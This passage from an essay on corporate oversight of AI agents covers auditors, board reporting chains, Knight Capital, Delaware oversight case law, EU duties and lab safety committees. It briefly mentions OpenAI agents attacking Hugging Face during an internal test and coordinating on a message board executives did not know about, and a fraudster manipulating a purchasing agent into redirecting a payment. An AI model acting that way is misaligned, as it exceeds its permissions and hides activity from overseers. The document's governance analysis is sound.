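Qualified auditors are also scarce. California's 2025 draft would have delayed audits until 2030 to let the auditing industry grow. Illinois chose 2028, while the companies in the accord are due to hire auditors about three months after signing it. Miles Brundage, who founded the nonprofit AVERI to promote such audits, told Fortune (2026) that existing accounting and testing firms could move into the field. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could take responsibility for the whole audit and bring in specialists in security or biology. This would let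 the few available specialists cover more audits, but the allegations against Delve illustrate the risk when customers want reports faster than anyone can test controls.

Even qualified auditors may do little more than complete a checklist. An ordinary control test of OpenAI's alert of 27 June, for example, would probably have found nothing wrong. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods, widen the scope when they find something worrying, and try to break safeguards instead of only reading about them. They also want to prevent developers from seeing the auditors' private tests or training models on them. These measures would help, but they require broader access than the accord promises.

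Many commentators on these rules stand to gain from them. Desai, whose firm sells AI audits, calls for minimum qualifications and accreditation. Law firms such as Skadden and Cooley advise developers on complying with the laws they explain. The contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* include staff of METR, Apollo Research and AIUC, which test or certify AI systems or may do so in future. AIUC helps fund AVERI. These interests don't make their arguments wrong, and the gaps in the accord are visible in its text. But estimates of how much auditing is necessary deserve more caution when they come from people who might sell audits.

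## What a board of directors can know

Directors usually meet every month or two and learn about the company's AI agents from papers that managers prepare. They can find out who is responsible for the agents, whether warnings reach those in charge and whether someone can stop the agents quickly. They can learn much less about how the agents will behave together. US courts mostly ask whether directors made an honest effort to stay informed, so a board can meet its legal duty while knowing little about the agents.

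### From an agent's action to the boardroom

Suppose the bank fraud described earlier has happened to the pump manufacturer. A fraudster persuaded the purchasing agent to change a supplier's bank details, and the payment agent paid €30,000 into the wrong account. The news might reach the board like this:

| Step | What it contains | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Both agents' records of the message, the change and the payment | Anything the software did not log |
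| Alert | "Payment to new account, €30,000, medium priority" | The fraudster's message and the purchasing agent's part |
| Team report | "One payment misdirected, bank details corrected" | The fact that another message could cause the same loss |
| Risk function's register | "Payment fraud: one incident, €30,000" | The fact that AI agents were involved |
| Internal audit | "Tested 25 payments, all matched an order" | Any check of the bank details |
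| Committee paper | "Payment controls: green" | Any reason for a director to ask a question |

Nobody in this example lied, and everybody had a good reason to shorten the report. But they ranked the incident by the money lost, even though the fraud would work just as well if the next invoice were for €3 million.

Companies usually divide the work of managing risk among three groups, which the Institute of Internal Auditors calls the Three Lines Model:

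- **Operating managers** run the agents and are responsible for the risks they create.
- **Risk and compliance staff** set limits, collect reports and challenge the managers.
- **Internal auditors** examine the work of both groups and report to the board, usually through its audit committee.

Internal audit is meant to give the board a separate source of information, because a chain of summaries loses detail quickly. In an invented example, news of an event passes through four handovers, first to an alert, then to a team report, the risk register and a committee paper. If each handover has an 80% chance of preserving the crucial detail, the board has a 41% chance of seeing it (0.8⁴). If internal auditors also have an independent 30% chance of finding the detail and reporting it directly, the board's chance rises to 59%. That gain disappears if the auditors work only from the risk register.

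A reassuring audit can also hide bad news. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019) describes such a case at Blue Bell, an American ice-cream maker. According to the shareholders' complaint, managers received ten positive tests in 2014 for listeria, a dangerous bacterium. The board minutes for that year mention sanitation only once, when an executive reported that an outside audit "went well". Three people died in the outbreak that followed.

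### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A software error on 1 August 2012 cost Knight Capital, a US broker, more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure from a single server to a certificate signed by the chief executive. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

The error was in a router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to the market. Knight's engineers had written new code for it that reused a switch. The switch had once turned on Power Peg, a function Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the new code. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

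When the market opened, orders on the eighth server turned Power Peg back on. The function should have stopped once it had bought or sold enough shares, but Knight had moved the counter that tracked those shares in 2005 without retesting the function. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the orders were complete, but that information never reached the router. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades.

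Knight had several chances to notice:

| Warning | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 8:01 a.m., 97 automated emails mentioned the router and "Power Peg disabled" | Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30, because Knight had not designed them as alerts |
| After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account | The monitoring screen did not show the account's $2 million limit or stop the trading |
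| Engineers tried to fix the router while it was still trading | They removed the new code from the seven working servers, which then made the same error |

The loss averaged more than $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes. The engineers had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the router. Some trading groups had limits, but Knight had no automatic limit for the whole company.

Five months earlier, the chief executive had signed the annual certificate that the SEC's rules require. It should have stated that Knight's risk controls complied with those rules, but it stated that Knight had "processes" to comply, which the SEC considered inadequate. The SEC found that the wording was an accident and that the chief executive had not noticed it.

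Correct wording would not have prevented the loss. The chief executive had received a report with sub-certifications from eight senior employees, all of whom believed that Knight complied. They based this belief on reviews by a supervisory control group, which followed procedures that the compliance department had drafted. A senior member of each business unit approved the work.

Knight's reviews were too narrow. The first assessment mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Staff later disagreed about whether some procedures required them to evaluate the controls or only to note that they existed. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market. It fixed that system without considering whether other systems could also send wrong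 orders.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, according to the SEC (2013). The case concerned the chief executive's certificate, not the directors' conduct, but a board that relied on the certificate would have had the same gap in its knowledge. The router was ordinary software, so a test could have reproduced its error exactly. Reviewers of AI agents would need to consider more kinds of failure, including some in which every component works as designed.

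### The duty of oversight in Delaware

About two-thirds of the largest US companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts strongly influence what directors must do. Shareholders can sue directors for failing to oversee the company. Delaware's Court of Chancery set out this duty of oversight in a 1996 case about Caremark, a health-care company. The court said boards should judge in good faith that the company's reporting system is "in concept and design adequate" to bring them timely information.

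The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the duty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) and said that directors breach it if they completely fail to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and consciously ignore it or its warnings. Either breach requires bad faith, which means that the directors knew they were not doing their job and were not merely careless.

| Case | What happened | What the board had | Result |
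|---|---|---|---|
| Caremark (1996) | The company paid large penalties over payments to doctors who referred patients | A compliance programme | The court approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing |
| *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) | A bank paid $50 million after employees broke rules against money laundering | Compliance policies and periodic reports | Claim dismissed |
| *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) | Contaminated ice cream killed three people | No committee, schedule or required reports on food safety | Claim went ahead |
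| Boeing (2021) | Two crashes killed 346 people | No adequate board-level monitoring of aircraft safety, according to the complaint | Claims against directors went ahead |
| SolarWinds (2022) | Hackers hid malicious code in software updates | Two responsible committees, but no cybersecurity report to the full board for 26 months | Claim dismissed |
| Boeing (2026) | A panel flew off an aircraft in flight | Safety discussions at every board meeting | Claim dismissed |

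When judges decide whether a claim can go ahead, they assume that the shareholders' specific allegations are true and ask whether those allegations would support a case. Allowing a claim to go ahead does not mean that the court found the directors liable.

In the Blue Bell case, Strine explained that the court was asking whether the board had tried to set up a reporting system, not how effective the system had been. Blue Bell had safety manuals, outside audits and government inspections. These informed managers, but no process required the managers to inform the board.

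SolarWinds, by contrast, shows how little oversight the law may require of a board. In *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), the Delaware Court of Chancery accepted that cybersecurity was critical to a company that sells software with access to its customers' systems. Yet the board had received no report on cybersecurity between the company's stock-market listing in 2018 and the discovery of the attack in December 2020. An outsider had warned the technical staff in 2019 about the password "solarwinds123", but the complaint did not allege that anyone told the directors.

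The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the claim because the board had assigned cybersecurity to two functioning committees, one of which had received a briefing. The court called the committees' conduct "far from ideal" but distinguished a "subpar reporting system" from no attempt at one. The directors had also never heard of the password, so they could not have ignored it in bad faith.

### Boeing before and after its reforms

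Boeing is a natural comparison because shareholders sued its directors twice. In 2021, the court let the claims against the directors proceed but dismissed those against the officers, according to Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. The settlement brought the company $237.5 million and a new board structure. Boeing created an Aerospace Safety Committee, required regular safety reports, and agreed to have at least three directors with relevant expertise.

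In January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, flew off a Boeing 737 at about 15,000 feet. Eight people had minor injuries, and shareholders sued again. Workers had removed four bolts for a repair and not put them back, and nobody had recorded the removal.

Zurn (2026) dismissed the new claims in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* on 13 August 2026. Boeing's safety committee had met at least 23 times in about two and a half years, and managers had reported on inexperienced workers, faulty parts from suppliers and poor record-keeping. The shareholders described these reports over 95 pages and presented nearly all of them as warnings. Zurn replied that treating them this way would turn thorough reporting into evidence of disloyalty.

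A warning counts only if it shows a clear need to act and resembles the harm that follows. In one case, a board knew that employees sometimes certified manufacturing steps incorrectly. The problem stayed at about the same level from 2021 to 2023, and managers reported that their efforts had not yet meaningfully reduced it. But the managers were still working on it, so the court saw a continuing risk that was being managed, not a warning that the directors had consciously ignored.

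The reforms improved what the board received and protected its members in court, but they did not stop the bolts from going missing. A company using AI agents could likewise form a committee, receive a quarterly paper on the agents and discuss it every time, without learning that two agents can together send money to a fraudster.

### How the duty might apply to AI agents

No Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI as of May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). The paper expects courts to apply existing principles and points out that opaque AI systems make internal monitoring harder. *Algorithmic Oversight* (Matera, 2026) describes the whole oversight doctrine as "structured around information". If so, a board cannot treat a lack of records as neutral, because information the company never captured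 cannot be reported to the board.

Recent court decisions differ on how readily directors can be held liable for failures of oversight. In 2025, the court let claims proceed against directors of Regions Bank. *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* (Yim, Cohen and Weiden) explains that the judge accepted that several weak warnings could together amount to a serious one. The directors had also allegedly delayed ending an illegal practice while they looked for a way to replace the revenue. *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (Bonadurer, 2026) reports another 2025 decision that let oversight claims continue. Yim and colleagues think the 2026 Boeing decision suggests a return to a narrower view, but they acknowledge that the facts differed because Boeing's board had spent years trying to improve safety.

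The difference could matter a lot for AI agents, because warnings about them may be scattered across teams and look minor, as the signs at OpenAI did before the Hugging Face attack. The reasoning in the Regions case would allow a court to consider these warnings together. Under the Boeing decision, shareholders would also have to show that the warnings resembled the eventual harm, which is difficult if the harm came from a combination of agents that nobody had seen before.

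Courts also distinguish business risk from legal risk. If the purchasing agent pays too much for bearings, the company suffers a business loss, and no Delaware court has held directors liable solely for failing to monitor business risk. But if the manufacturer's agents help to fix prices, the company may be breaking competition law, and directors who knowingly allow it can be held liable. Illinois's SB 315 will add to the legal risks for the largest AI developers, because a report that a developer is ignoring its own safety framework would give its board notice of a possible breach of law.

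### Directors' duties in Europe

European Union law gives boards more specific tasks in cybersecurity. The NIS2 directive, adopted in 2022, requires the management bodies of companies in important sectors to approve and oversee the company's cybersecurity measures and to take training. National laws must make it possible to hold these bodies liable for breaches of the rules. The directive covers makers of machinery, so a pump manufacturer with 50 or more employees would probably fall under it.

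Banks and other financial firms in the EU have faced stricter rules since January 2025 under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). Their management bodies bear ultimate responsibility for technology risk and must set up channels that inform them of major technology incidents, contracts with technology suppliers, and planned material changes at those suppliers. A bank whose payment agent runs on an outside company's model might therefore have to tell its board before the supplier makes an important change to the model. A Delaware court has no comparable list and would ask whether the directors had made an honest effort.

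These European duties are easier to check because they name things a board must do. But they concern cybersecurity and the resilience of technology, so they might not cover an agent that works as designed and buys ten years' worth of bearings. A board could also approve a document, attend the training and still misunderstand the agents.

### How many boards oversee AI

Good figures on board oversight are scarce, and most describe AI in general, not agents. The accounting firm EY examined the 2025 disclosures of 80 companies from the Fortune 100, the largest US companies by revenue. It found that 40% had made at least one board committee responsible for AI, up from 11% a year earlier. Companies usually give the job to an existing committee, such as the audit committee.

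These figures show what very large companies tell their shareholders. A company may oversee AI without saying so, or may add "AI" to a committee's duties and rarely discuss it. EY also advises boards on AI oversight, so it benefits from their interest in it.

A 2024 survey of 118 financial firms by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority gives better evidence about the levels below the board. Of the firms that used AI or planned to, 84% had someone accountable for their approach to it. But most firms divided accountability among three or more people or bodies, and 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used. The regulators attributed this limited understanding largely to models from outside suppliers. The survey is two years old, and only 2% of the uses it covered made fully autonomous decisions, so it may understate the problem for firms that now use agents.

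### Safety committees at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI has had an independent Safety and Security Committee since September 2024. Its first chair was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Company leaders brief the committee on safety tests before major releases, and it can delay a release until they deal with its concerns. When OpenAI changed its corporate structure in October 2025, it agreed with Delaware's attorney general to keep the committee within the nonprofit that controls the company.

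This power is unusually strong, but its clearest use is at release, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops its models, so it could have asked about such tests, but it would first have needed to know that something was wrong. Even executives who dealt with the earlier outage did not know about the agents' message board.

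Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no shares in the company and can appoint a majority of its board. Under the 2024 version of its safety policy, the chief executive and another senior officer decided whether a model's safeguards were adequate. They had to share the decision and the reports behind it with the board and the trust before going ahead.

This let people without a financial interest in the release object to it. But they still depended on the company's reports, and in its February 2026 risk report Anthropic overlooked the contractor platforms where its filters were off. The White House accord may lead other developers to form such committees, although Stan reports that the six companies only "aim" to hold a first review by 31 January 2027.

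### What directors can check, and what they can limit

Directors can test the reporting chain instead of trusting a diagram of it. They could ask internal auditors to plant a harmless fault, such as a false change of bank details in a copy of the ledger, and measure how long a report of it takes to reach the committee. If the report never arrives, the auditors can find the step where it stopped. The test shows only whether the chain worked for one anticipated fault.

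Directors can also ask for a drill in which staff stop the agents, preferably at night or on a weekend. The person on duty should be able to stop them without first finding the cause of the fault, since Knight Capital's engineers made matters worse while they looked for it. The drill should also test what happens to half-finished work, because an emergency stop that leaves orders open but blocks the payments may cause a different problem.

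Checking that every agent has an owner is straightforward, but the board also needs to know who is responsible for all of them together. The inventory of agents should come from more than one source. For example, internal auditors could compare it with the accounts that can reach the bank and with the software vendor's invoices to find agents that nobody listed. Directors can also meet the auditors without managers in the room, so that the auditors can say what they were unable to examine.

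Directors cannot use any of this to predict how the agents will behave together next month. The manufacturer's board, for example, cannot predict whether three suppliers' sales agents will push one another's prices up, even if one of its directors has a doctorate in computer science. As described earlier, testing the agents together would reduce the uncertainty, but only within limits.

Directors can limit some losses without predicting the behaviour that causes them. If an agent can spend at most r euros an hour and someone will stop it within t hours, it can spend at most

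r × t

Suppose the payment agent can pay up to €200,000 an hour. If it goes wrong at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody notices until 8 a.m. on Monday, it could pay out €12.4 million in those 62 hours. If software blocks all payments after the first €2 million until a person lifts the block, the possible loss falls to €2 million, whatever the cause.

The limit has to cover the whole company. If each of ten factories has an agent with its own €2 million limit, the company's exposure is €20 million, and a single false report could mislead all ten agents at once. A spending limit also doesn't protect against leaked data, damage to another company's systems or a contract that commits the manufacturer to years of purchases. Those risks need separate limits on what the agents can access, whom they can contact and what they can sign.

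### Is this different from any other complex technology?

Airline directors cannot judge an engine's design, and bank directors may not understand every formula their traders use. They rely on specialists, which courts allow. On this view, AI agents are no different, and boards that demand to understand them will waste time on details that managers should handle.

Boeing's directors could not have seen the missing bolts from the boardroom. Knight Capital's loss shows that simple software can also interact in unexpected ways and cause damage before a committee could meet. Allowing directors to use only technology they can predict would rule out most of modern industry.

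Specialists who assess AI agents have less to rely on than specialists in fields such as aviation. An aircraft engine has an approved design, a maintenance history and decades of accident investigations behind it, and its maker cannot replace it overnight without telling the airline, whereas the supplier of an AI sales agent can replace the underlying model without telling its customer. Specialists also disagree about how much a test of an AI agent proves, so a director who defers to them gets a less certain answer than an airline's director would.

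Boards cannot reasonably be expected to predict how their AI agents will behave, but that does not justify treating a green rating in a committee paper as equivalent to an engine's safety certificate. When specialists can say little about how an agent is likely to behave, directors have more reason to insist on limits that work however it behaves.

### Five questions for managers and auditors

The manufacturer's directors do not need to read transcripts to find out whether their information is any good. They could start with these questions:

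| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Which agents can spend money, change records or contact outsiders, and who is responsible for them as a group? | An inventory that internal auditors have compared with bank access and network logs, and the name of a person with authority over all the agents |
| How much could the agents cost us before someone stops them? | The company-wide limits, and the timed result of a recent drill outside office hours |
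| Which serious warning did someone decide not to act on last quarter? | The original alert, the decision and the reasons, for cases that internal auditors chose |
| Who last tested the agents together, and what has changed since? | A report with the model versions, shared files and planted faults, plus a list of later changes |
| What could the auditors not examine? | The auditors' own answer, in a meeting without managers |

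Directors should look closely at how managers word their answers. "We have a process for stopping the agents" has the same weakness as the certificate at Knight, because it doesn't show that the process works. If a manager instead says "The duty engineer stopped all the agents in four minutes on Sunday 8 November, and two orders remained open", the board can check the claim and ask about the open orders at the next meeting.
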